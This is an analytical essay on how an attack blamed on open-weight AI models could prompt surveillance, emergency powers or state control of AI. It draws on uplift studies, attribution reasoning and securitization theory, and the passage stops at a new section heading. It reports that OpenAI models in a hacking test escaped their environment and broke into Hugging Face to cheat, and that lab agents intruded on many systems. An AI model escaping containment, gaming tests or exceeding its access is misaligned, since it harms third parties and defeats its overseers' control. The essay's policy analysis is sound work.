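# How a crisis blamed on open-weight AI models could lead to emergency centralization of power

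## Open-weight models and the argument in outline

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, change and run the model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people use it through an app or a paid connection. Many supporters of open weights make the political argument that if thousands of companies, universities and individuals hold capable AI, no single government or firm controls it. The Brookings commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns of "an overconcentration of power" if a handful of closed providers dominate.

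Another worry is that open-weight models could help bring about the concentration of power that their supporters hope to avoid. Someone could use an open-weight model to cause a disaster, and governments could respond with mass surveillance, emergency powers or direct control of the AI industry.

### What release changes

An AI model is a very long list of numbers plus a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. Anyone who has the finished list has the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers a model with 2.8 trillion of these numbers. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

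Running such a model is harder than storing it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify. They conclude that the added risk from frontier models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. The claim that anyone can run an open-weight model is therefore nearly true of small models but much less true of the largest. Open-weight models also differ from open-source ones, which by the standard definition require an account of the training data. The software foundation Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none provided one.

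Open and closed models differ in four respects that matter for the politics of a crisis. The first is monitoring. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developer of a closed model sees users' requests and can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and ban people. Nobody can monitor a model this way when it runs on a stranger's machine. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of open models also lose the ability to trace a particular misuse back to its source. That will make it harder to establish after an attack which model the attacker used.

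Open and closed models also differ in how they can be patched. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, which it could do because every user depended on the copy it controlled. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but it only helps where people choose to install it, and anyone exploiting the fault has no reason to.

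A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterward. For example, OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If OpenAI stopped offering it, existing copies would still work, and their holders could keep sharing them. Most of the argument about crisis and centralization depends on release being irreversible.

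Finally, safeguards last longer on closed models than on open ones. Users sometimes find prompts that get around a closed model's safeguards, but the developer can keep repairing them. People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards and share the altered copy. The developer of an open model can still limit what the model learns during training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had cut hacking data before it released the weights of its newest model. Filtering training data has markedly reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but one attempt on gpt-oss did not work. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether this approach works for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

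All four differences look like advantages to users. A hospital or ministry can keep its data on its own machines and build on a model that no provider can alter or retire.

### How far open models trail

The strongest open-weight models now come from China. The leader is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek among those it overtook on a widely used index of test results. Z.ai's GLM series has done especially well on hacking tests. The leading American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, and in France, Mistral also publishes weights. The Chinese companies' motive is partly commercial. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a Z.ai product director who said that openness was necessary, for now,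 to get people to use the company's models.

After a disaster, officials in Washington or London who wanted to restrain the maker of the leading open model would be dealing with a company in China, and copies of the model would already be on machines in their own countries. It would be easier for them to impose measures on people and firms at home.

Open models are roughly three to six months behind closed ones in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo 177. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier, because a model's lag grows daily until a better open one appears. The research group Epoch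 AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index, and Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. All these comparisons use released models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Hacking ability matters more here, and the lag in it looks somewhat longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on single hacking tasks and on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) cautioned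 in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores came from only a few tests.

The newest result is from December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap between open and closed models "has broadly held" as both have become more capable. On three new ranges with stronger defences, Kimi matched a closed Anthropic model from June, even though Moonshot had cut hacking data from Kimi's training. The cut may have made Kimi weaker than it would otherwise have been.

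AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag when it evaluated the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026), while AISI put it five months behind on single hacking tasks. Both figures could be right, because the institutes used different tests and CAISI's figure covers capabilities in aggregate. Still, the difference is a reason to treat any single figure as accurate to within a few months at best.

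A lag in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and found that it never managed the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 tries, while the best closed models succeeded in about 20. Kimi K3 did complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about well-guarded targets.

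Defenders can use these estimates to prepare. If a closed model shows a dangerous hacking ability today, they should expect an open model to have a similar ability in about half a year. AISI warns against extending its results to other fields, so they are weak evidence of how soon open models could match closed ones at, for example, helping with biological weapons.

### Three forms of centralization

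"Centralization" here means shifting decisions about AI, information or people to a few officials or firms. It can take three forms, which don't have to happen together.

Surveillance lets the state know more about what people do. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets the government require telecommunications companies to keep records of their customers' internet connections for up to a year. Parliament passed it as an ordinary law, without a declared emergency or control over any AI company.

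Emergency powers let officials give orders that ordinary procedure would block or delay. In January 2021, the government of Quebec used its public health emergency powers to impose a night-time curfew, which severely restricted millions of people without depending on a new surveillance system.

State control of AI gives officials a say over what developers may build, release or sell. Officials can steer a private company without owning it, through licences, contracts, orders and pressure, which some writers call soft nationalization. Milder steps came under discussion in July 2026 without a catastrophe to prompt them. American officials accused Moonshot of training its models on the outputs of American ones, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and trade blacklisting "will be on the table". Uren wrote the same month that Beijing was reportedly considering limits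 on the export of Chinese models. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

A prediction that a crisis would "centralize power" is too vague to test unless it specifies a form of centralization. A country might respond to an AI-assisted attack with a licensing law for developers and no new surveillance, or the reverse.

### The chain

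The argument that openness could defeat its own purpose has six links.

1. **A damaging attack occurs.** People deliberately use an AI model to cause mass harm or severe disruption (a misuse crisis, for short). Small crimes with AI help happen already and have not been enough.
2. **Open-weight models get the blame.** Officials, investigators or the press conclude that an open model made the attack possible. The conclusion could be wrong and still have its political effect.
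3. **The public and legislators accept exceptional measures.** They come to see open AI as a threat so grave that normal rules should give way, a process that political scientists call securitization.
4. **Governments have the powers, or obtain them.** Either existing law already allows the measures, or legislatures pass new law quickly.
5. **The powers reach beyond the attackers.** They fall on ordinary users, researchers and companies that had nothing to do with the attack. Irreversible release gives this step its logic: if nobody can recall the copies, officials can argue that they must watch or restrict everyone who might hold one.
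6. **The powers persist.** They outlast the danger that justified them.

The argument depends on every step. If investigators trace the attack to a stolen password and a closed chatbot, the attack doesn't support a case against open models. If the new powers apply only to the culprits, the result is law enforcement rather than a centralization of power. If the powers lapse after six months, they may do real damage in that time, but they don't create a lasting concentration of power.

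The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the attack multiplied by the probability of each later link given all the ones before it. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has happened and each of the five remaining links has an 80 per cent chance of following. The chain then completes about a third of the time. At 50 per cent each, it completes about 3 per cent of the time. Fairly small disagreements about individual links therefore lead to much larger ones about the conclusion. The links are not independent, however. An attack that killed thousands would make blame, fear, new law and broad enforcement all more likely, so someone who estimated each link separately for a typical attack and multiplied the results would probably get too low a number.

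A closed model could set off a similar sequence. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its closed models, with their safeguards off, when the models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. No person intended the intrusion, which Brookings calls inadvertent, so it was not misuse in the sense used above. But a much worse break-in by closed models could produce the same fear and demand for action, and the rest of the sequence could then follow.

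A government would probably respond differently to a disaster involving a closed model, because it would know which company to call and that company could switch the model off. It would have less reason to monitor the general public and more reason to take control of the company. If the company serves hundreds of millions of people, taking control of it would itself concentrate considerable power. A ban on open weights would therefore remove only one way a crisis could centralize control, in which officials can say that the model is already everywhere and that only broad measures will work.

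## The triggering attack and how it is blamed on an open model

No AI-assisted attack has yet been large enough to set off the chain. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, written for Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) supposed that the first one had already happened and tried to work out what led to it. They looked at how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They also sketched two scenarios and made nine predictions specific enough to be proved wrong.

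Stephen Casper explained the group's thinking in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The group counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, thresholds it took from laws on frontier AI. Casper thought it fairly easy to predict that the harm would come through biology, chemistry or hacking. He also expected the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. We can learn little about open models in particular from that second expectation, since it mainly rules out well-guarded closed models.

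A billion dollars is also a low threshold for a cyberattack. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released destructive software called NotPetya in Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world and cost about $10 billion by the White House's estimate. The US government responded with sanctions and, later, criminal charges. In May 2021 a much less costly attack shut the Colonial Pipeline, which carries a large share of the fuel used on the US East Coast, for five days. Drivers queued for petrol, and within weeks the US government had issued new security rules for pipelines. The visibility of a disruption probably influences the government's response as much as its cost does.

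### Cyber, biological and conventional attacks

The best-documented dangerous ability of open models is hacking, as the AI Security Institute's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. A real attack can spread through thousands of organisations in hours. It would usually do most of its damage through lost money and services, and cause deaths only indirectly, for example by preventing hospitals from treating patients. Defenders can use the same models, but they have to cover every way in while an attacker needs only one, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

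In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which an attack on a major payments system cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. The scenario was a stress test and doesn't show that such an attack is likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is more relevant because it asked AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public about losses from cybercrime, the chance of an AI harm event short of a global catastrophe, and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. But because the harm and the restriction were forecast separately, the results don't show how likely a restriction would be once the harm had happened.

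A biological attack could kill far more people, and it would unfold more slowly. Victims would fall ill days after exposure, and doctors might at first mistake the outbreak for a natural one. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated that, under its assumptions, AI could raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent. At those rates, the chance of at least one such epidemic within ten years would rise from about 1.5 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. These estimates rely heavily on judgement because there are almost no past cases.

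The few past cases suggest caution about the higher numbers. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, describes a long history of hype about such attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and a great deal of money, yet its 1995 nerve gas attack on the crowded Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Bergen calls the weapons such groups can manage "weapons of mass disruption", which kill relatively few people but spread panic. The low death tolls are not very reassuring about the risk of centralization, because the anthrax letters of 2001 killed only five people and still frightened people across the United States.

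Conventional attacks are much more common. According to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) argues that AI companies have neglected this danger and focused on exotic weapons. The article compares the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14 people, with the 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve. The comparison is slightly oversimplified, because the Paris attackers were a larger team and several had fought in Syria, which gave them experience that a chatbot can't supply.

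A crisis over open models seems most likely to begin with a cyberattack, because the software is the weapon and open models are demonstrably good at the work. A shooting or bombing seems less likely to start one, because the model's part in it would not be obvious at first. Police might find out weeks later that the attacker had asked a chatbot for advice, and by then the public would already think of the event as a shooting or bombing. Bombers also learned from manuals and magazines long before chatbots existed. Still, Breaking Defense warns that a major attack with AI help could bring heavy-handed rules, including compulsory data collection and limits on distributing models. A biological attack is less likely than a cyberattack in any given year but would probably do more to change politics.

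### How much open models help attackers

Researchers call a model's contribution to an attack "uplift", meaning the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, compared with the same attacker working without the model. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, calculate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the severity of a success. They judge that AI help with planning will probably raise the number of attempts and their chance of success. They are less sure about severity, because an attacker with a better plan still has to carry it out in the physical world.

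Modest effects can compound in this formula. If AI led to 20 per cent more attempts and made each one 20 per cent more likely to succeed, expected harm would rise by 44 per cent with no change in severity. These percentages are illustrative, and Kempkey and colleagues say they judge only the direction of each change, not its size.

The easiest evidence to collect on uplift from open models is a test of what a model knows. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested its practical knowledge of laboratory biology. As Zhang recounts, it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Other leading open models, which people could already download, did about as well, and the best models of either kind came within five points of the estimated score of a human expert. OpenAI concluded that the release could still add some new biological capability. David Krueger,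 a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Other tests measure whether a model will cooperate. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It judged that almost a third of the responses gave meaningful uplift. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five of the models failed the test. These results measure how useful the answers looked to the graders. They are also a weak basis for comparing open models with closed ones, because the sample included only four closed models.

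In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience complete tasks relevant to work with viruses. Of the 153 participants, some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI and 7 per cent of those without it completed the core tasks, so AI gave no measurable advantage in completing them. However, those models are now well over a year old, and the best open models today are much stronger.

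Police and researchers have also linked AI to real attacks and plots. Police described the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. Indian investigators have reportedly said that the main suspect in the Delhi bombing of November 2025 learned about making a rocket from YouTube and ChatGPT. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *Tell me how to make a bomb* opens with a teenager in Montreal whom police suspected of planning a school attack, possibly with the help of AI. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) reports that the Nigerian group Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and daily operations. Juelich also co-wrote the Belfer pre-mortem.

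The only model named in these accounts of bombings is ChatGPT, which is closed. Attackers may prefer the most familiar model. Closed-model use may also be easier for police to discover, since they can ask a company for a suspect's chats but have no one to ask about a model on the suspect's own laptop. We therefore can't infer from the known cases how often attackers use open models.

Terrorism specialists tend to be less alarmed than AI specialists. CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent but not to greatly increase the number of sophisticated attacks, because many plots fail through stress, inexperience or bad logistics. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* notes that many of the predicted threats are still hypothetical and that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable tools.

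In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke think AI makes the worst scenarios involving the Islamic State more severe, but the more likely ones only moderately more severe. In June 2025 the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan told its supporters that using AI was a personal religious duty, then withdrew the statement. Broekaert and Clarke found that its advice on chatbots showed a shallow understanding of the technology. They also note that the Islamic State's car bombs declined in quality during the battle for Mosul, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died, and written instructions did not make up for their loss.

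This scepticism is well founded for terrorist groups but applies less to criminal gangs and state hackers, who have more technical skill, adopt new tools faster, and are more likely to carry out a major cyberattack.

### Three questions after an attack

After a disaster, people would want to know whether an open-weight AI model caused it. This involves three questions, and investigators could answer one correctly and the others wrongly.

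Establishing who carried out a cyberattack often takes months. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, nearly eight months after it struck. Attackers also plant false clues. Parts of the malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics resembled the work of North Korean hackers. The security company Kaspersky found that someone had forged the resemblance, and American prosecutors later charged Russian officers over the attack.

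Another question is which model the attackers used, if any. They may have used several, or an altered copy of one. In May 2026, CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on Hugging Face that anyone could download.

The last and hardest question is whether the attack would have succeeded without the model. Researchers face a similar question before release, when they try to measure a model's marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people can already do. Zhang notes that they often struggle to agree on a baseline for comparison. After an attack, the baseline is what this attacker would have done otherwise. They might have turned to a different open model, a closed one, a manual or a skilled friend. The Colonial Pipeline hackers got in through an old account with a leaked password. If they had also used an AI model to draft the ransom note, it would have been true that criminals used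 AI in the attack, but the pipeline would have closed without it.

Even a model that helps attackers a lot may not have been decisive in a given case. Suppose a certain kind of attacker succeeds 20 per cent of the time without a model and 30 per cent of the time with it. The model raises the chance of success by half, but 20 of every 30 successes with it would have happened anyway, assuming it never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked. The chance that any particular success depended on the model is therefore one in three. That chance would exceed one half only if the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success.

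### Evidence when no company holds the logs

With a closed model, investigators can start from the developer's records. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. Because the company had the hackers' requests, it could ban their accounts and estimate that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. If the same hackers had run an open model on their own machines, no company would have had anything to report, and investigators would have had to rely on the following kinds of evidence.

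| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model files and saved chats on a suspect's computer | Which model the suspect had, and perhaps what they asked it | Police need a suspect first, and many people have such files for ordinary reasons |
| Prompts or a model's name inside malicious software | Which model the programmer meant the software to use | The name may be a false clue, or the software may never have run in an attack |
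| Records of downloads or rented computers | That an account holder obtained a model, or the machines to run one | People pass copies around privately, and the records may not show what the model did |
| The style of the code or text | That some AI model probably helped | Developers train models on one another's outputs, so styles overlap |
| Confessions and messages between attackers | How they worked and where they got stuck | People boast and lie |

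Records of rented computers are more useful for the largest models than for small ones, because a small model runs on a good laptop and so leaves no rental record.

Most of this evidence helps show which model the attackers used, but only the last kind helps much in showing whether they needed it. A folder containing the model's weights would not be strong evidence of uplift, but a message in which an attacker complains of being stuck for a month would be, if a later message showed that a model had solved the problem.

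### How much a trace of a model proves

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before examining any computers, investigators think there is a 0.3 probability that an open model was essential to an attack. If it was essential, they have a 0.9 chance of finding traces of one. If it was not, they still have a 0.4 chance, because attackers may have used an open model for minor tasks or just had one installed. They then find traces.

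Imagine 1,000 attacks like this. An open model is essential in 300 of them, and investigators find traces in 270 of those. It is not essential in the other 700, and they find traces in 280. That makes 550 attacks with traces, of which 270 depended on the model:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 0.49

The discovery has raised the probability from 30 per cent to about 49 per cent, which is a large increase but still leaves the investigators with roughly even odds.

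The result depends heavily on the 0.4 chance that investigators would find an open model on the attacker's computer even if it was not essential to the attack. As open models become as common as web browsers, investigators will find them on most attackers' computers, whatever the attackers used them for. If that chance rose to 0.8, finding a model would raise the probability that it was essential only from 30 to about 33 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, investigators would need evidence 21 times as likely to turn up when the model was essential as when it was not. Saved chats that show the model solving the hardest part of the attack might be that strong.

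### Why officials may sound more certain

An official who said on television that there was a 49 per cent chance the attackers had needed an open model would sound evasive. It is easier to call it "an AI-enabled attack". That phrase would be accurate if the attackers had used AI at all, but many listeners would take it to mean that AI made the attack possible.

Officials face the most pressure to explain an attack when they know the least about it. CSIS describes how rumours and false reports spread in the first hours after an attack. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, amateur investigators online wrongly named a university student, Sunil Tripathi, as a suspect, and news media repeated the claim. AI-generated images and recordings will make such mistakes easier. If officials wait for better evidence, other people will offer explanations in the meantime.

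Some of those involved would also benefit if an open model were blamed. An agency that had failed to fix a known weakness would look better if the attackers had used an unprecedented tool. Companies that sell closed models would gain if the public blamed open ones, and if the model were Chinese, politicians could blame a foreign rival. They could all encourage these conclusions without lying, by stressing the evidence that suited them, while the rest might stay secret to protect an investigation or an intelligence source.

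Governments sometimes assign blame slowly, as they did with NotPetya, and the FBI took almost seven years to settle publicly on a culprit for the anthrax letters. In those cases investigators had to work out who did it, which they have long practice in doing. They have much less practice in stating how much a piece of software contributed to a crime, and no familiar wording for saying that it helped somewhat.

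### PromptLock

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET said it had found the first known ransomware powered by AI, which it called PromptLock. Ransomware locks up a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to write parts of its own code while it ran. OpenAI had released this open model only three weeks earlier.

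Raz and colleagues at New York University had built the program to study whether a language model could run a ransomware attack from start to finish, and they described it in a paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025). During testing, they had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website where people check files for malicious code and security companies look for new threats. Nothing in the files showed that they came from a university. About a week after its announcement, ESET added a note connecting PromptLock to the academic project.

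ESET's original account was more careful than many of the headlines. The company wrote that it had not seen PromptLock in a real attack and that the program looked like a proof of concept. It also identified the model correctly, because the model was specified in the code. But ESET could not tell from the code who had written the program or why. Since there had been no victims, the question of whether the model was essential to an attack did not arise.

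The researchers were easy to find and had every reason to come forward. If they had been criminals, they would not have done so, and the mistake might have lasted much longer. If PromptLock had appeared in the same week as a real attack on hospitals, investigators or reporters could easily have connected the two.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The other case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills. The attack was traced to these closed models, but it might have looked like an example of the dangers of openness because so many people download open models from Hugging Face. The only prominent open model involved was Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyse the intrusion.

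Nobody intended this episode, and it was not the only one of its kind. According to Pazzanese, agents from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI broke into hundreds of company and government systems in Australia and the United States during 2026. After a serious intrusion, investigators now have to consider that there may be no human attacker, even though asking who was responsible usually assumes that someone meant to do it.

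It was unusually easy to tell whether the model was essential, because the models had carried out the intrusion themselves. But anyone who learned only that a Chinese open model had been processing data from the break-in might have suspected the wrong model. In the Bayesian example, this case would be one of the 280 attacks in which investigators find traces of an open model that was not essential.

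The incident led to bills in legislatures, but officials could not plausibly blame it on open weights once they knew where it came from. They knew because OpenAI had run the test and could match the intrusion to its own activity. If someone had launched the same intrusion with a copy of GLM 5.2 running on a private machine, Z.ai would have had no records to check.

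## How an attack becomes a case for exceptional measures

The intrusion at Hugging Face led to bills but not to emergency measures, and governments leave many deadlier problems to ordinary politics. Andrej Zwitter and Jaap de Wilde, two scholars of international relations, compared road deaths with deaths from terrorism. Traffic killed about 150,000 people a year in 56 countries across Europe, North America and Central Asia, while terrorists killed about 5,300 a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004. Governments handled road safety through routine regulation but made terrorism a top priority, so something besides the number of deaths must affect whether people accept exceptional measures.

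### Securitization theory

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives the best-known account of what else matters. It defines "security" as a way of treating an issue. In ordinary politics, people argue about a problem, budget for it and pass laws about it by the usual procedures. Securitization takes the problem out of ordinary politics. People come to accept that something they value may not survive unless the government acts at once, and that normal rules shouldn't hold the government back.

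The process begins when a securitizing actor, usually a political leader or senior official, declares a threat to a "referent object", meaning whatever has to survive, such as a state, a population or an economy. The actor also demands exceptional measures and needs an audience to agree. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) describe "existential threat" as a sort of code name for a severe and acute danger to the existing order. The danger doesn't have to be capable of destroying the country, or even to be real.

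Declaring a threat is a securitizing move, and it succeeds as securitization when the audience accepts the claim. If a senator tells a nearly empty chamber that open-weight models endanger the nation and nobody takes up the idea, the move has failed. For Buzan and colleagues, acceptance had to be wide enough for the government to justify exceptional measures, even if it never adopted them.

They thought a claim was more likely to succeed if it followed a familiar plot, with a deadly threat, a point of no return, and a way out. It also helped if the speaker had authority and if the threat resembled things people already feared, such as tanks massing on a border. Open-weight models suit part of this plot unusually well, because releasing the weights is irreversible. The way out is harder to supply, because an official who says that nobody can recall the copies still has to explain what emergency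 measures would achieve.

### Revisions to the theory

Thierry Balzacq objected in 2005 that the original version made persuasion look too much like a ceremony, in which the effect follows once the right person says the right words. But the same speech can work in one month and fail in another. A book he later edited treats the audience as central and assumes that speakers and their circumstances shape each other. It also stresses what he calls the dispositif, roughly the laws, agencies and tools already in place, which influence what a government does next.

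He also distinguished the public's moral support from the formal support of a body, such as a parliament, that can authorise the measures. A government can have one without the other. Paul Roe (2008) studied Britain's decision to invade Iraq and argued that an audience can agree that a threat exists without agreeing on the response. Tony Blair had much more trouble persuading the public that war was necessary than that Saddam Hussein was dangerous, but the House of Commons voted for war and Britain invaded. According to *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, the audience is still the part of the theory most in need of work.

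Didier Bigo and others in the Paris School doubt that dramatic speeches matter so much. In Bigo's account, police, border officials, intelligence agencies and their contractors turn issues into security problems through daily routines, such as building databases, writing risk profiles and deciding whom to check. Each step looks administrative, and nobody needs to declare an emergency. If Bigo is right, someone who watches only for emergency decrees after an AI attack could miss most of the centralization.

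In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Rita Floyd adapts just war theory to determine when securitization is morally justified. On her account, there must be a real existential threat to something worth protecting, and the people who act must intend to deal with that threat. They must expect to do more good than harm, have a better chance of success than less drastic options would offer, and stop when the threat has passed. These tests allow a government to respond forcefully to a real danger. But even after a terrible attack, monitoring everyone who had downloaded a model could fail them if it had little chance of stopping the next one.

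### Whether the theory can predict anything

Critics complain that securitization theory explains cases after the fact and predicts little. A scholar can say that the audience must have accepted the threat if a government adopts emergency powers, and must have rejected it if the government doesn't, so the theory fits either result without showing why it happened.

Defenders can reply that the theory was mainly meant to describe how an issue becomes a security issue, which is useful even without forecasts. A better reply is to make the theory testable by measuring acceptance separately from the outcome, with polls, votes and the positions of people whose cooperation the government needs. If a government imposed sweeping controls on AI without any prominent claim of existential danger, the 1998 version would explain very little and Bigo's would look much better. The 1998 version would also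 be weakened if voters, legislators and industry all accepted such a claim and the government's options didn't widen at all.

The theory is still far from providing probabilities. It is most useful here as a list of things to check before and after an attack.

### How terrorism changes public opinion

The general public is one possible audience for the argument that an attack justifies exceptional measures, and researchers have often measured how terrorism affects its political attitudes. Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* combines 1,733 estimates from 326 studies covering more than 400,000 people. It converts each estimate to a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

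| Attitude | Average correlation with terrorism |
|---|---|
| Hostility to outsiders | 0.126 |
| Political conservatism, all measures | 0.131 |
| Support for stricter security at the expense of civil liberties | 0.164 |
| Rallying to the nation and its leaders | 0.090 |

These effects are small. Godefroidt gives the example of someone who feels neutral about illegal immigrants and rates them at 50 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). On average, terrorism would lower that rating to about 43.

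The averages may also overstate what an attack causes. Many studies asked people how much they worried about terrorism and compared the answers with their politics, but people with harsher views may worry more to begin with. The correlation with conservative attitudes was 0.158 for perceptions of threat but only 0.072 for exposure to a specific act of violence.

The evidence that people rally round their leaders after an attack depends heavily on 11 September 2001. The correlation was 0.224 in studies that referred to that day's attacks and 0.061 in the others. In Israel it was close to zero. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust*, found that much of the European evidence came from unusual cases such as the Charlie Hebdo attack in 2015. An AI attack could easily bring a president less support than George W. Bush gained.

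In *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?*, Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez analyzed an updated set of studies and found no decline in the effect of attacks once they allowed for differences between the attacks and between the studies. This contradicts some scholars' suggestion that Western publics are now used to terrorism and no longer react. The average attack moved attitudes by 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out people's views are). The effect varied widely, though, and for nearly half of the 15 attacks they examined, including the London bombings of 2005 and the Boston Marathon bombing, they could not rule out an effect of zero.

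A small shift in opinion can still matter politically. Suppose the public is evenly divided over a surveillance law and opinions follow a bell curve. A shift of 0.16 standard deviations towards the law would turn a 50–50 split into about 56–44. A shift of 0.30, about the size of the largest effects in the study, would make it 62–38. Politicians may also react to what they imagine voters want, as Godefroidt points out, so the effect on policy could be larger than the effect on opinion.

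This research covers a narrow range of attacks and countries. About 61 per cent of Godefroidt's estimates concern Islamist terrorism and 2 per cent far-right terrorism, and only seven of the studies took place outside the West. Effects were weaker when the attackers were not Islamists. Hostility rose most towards groups that people associated with the attackers. If that pattern carried over to AI, an attack that used a Chinese model might harden attitudes to China more than attitudes to open weights, but nobody has tested this.

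The public is also already uneasy about AI. Breaking Defense notes that AI development, especially the building of data centres, polls poorly with Americans, and expects a major attack to add to their anxiety about the technology's spread. That would help officials because, as Buzan and colleagues describe, people accept a claim more easily when they are already worried. But general unease is weak evidence of which measures people would support, and many have probably never heard of open weights.

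### The debate over Kimi K3

In July and August 2026, the US government debated whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. No disaster had occurred, so the episode shows how far the case for restrictions can advance without one.

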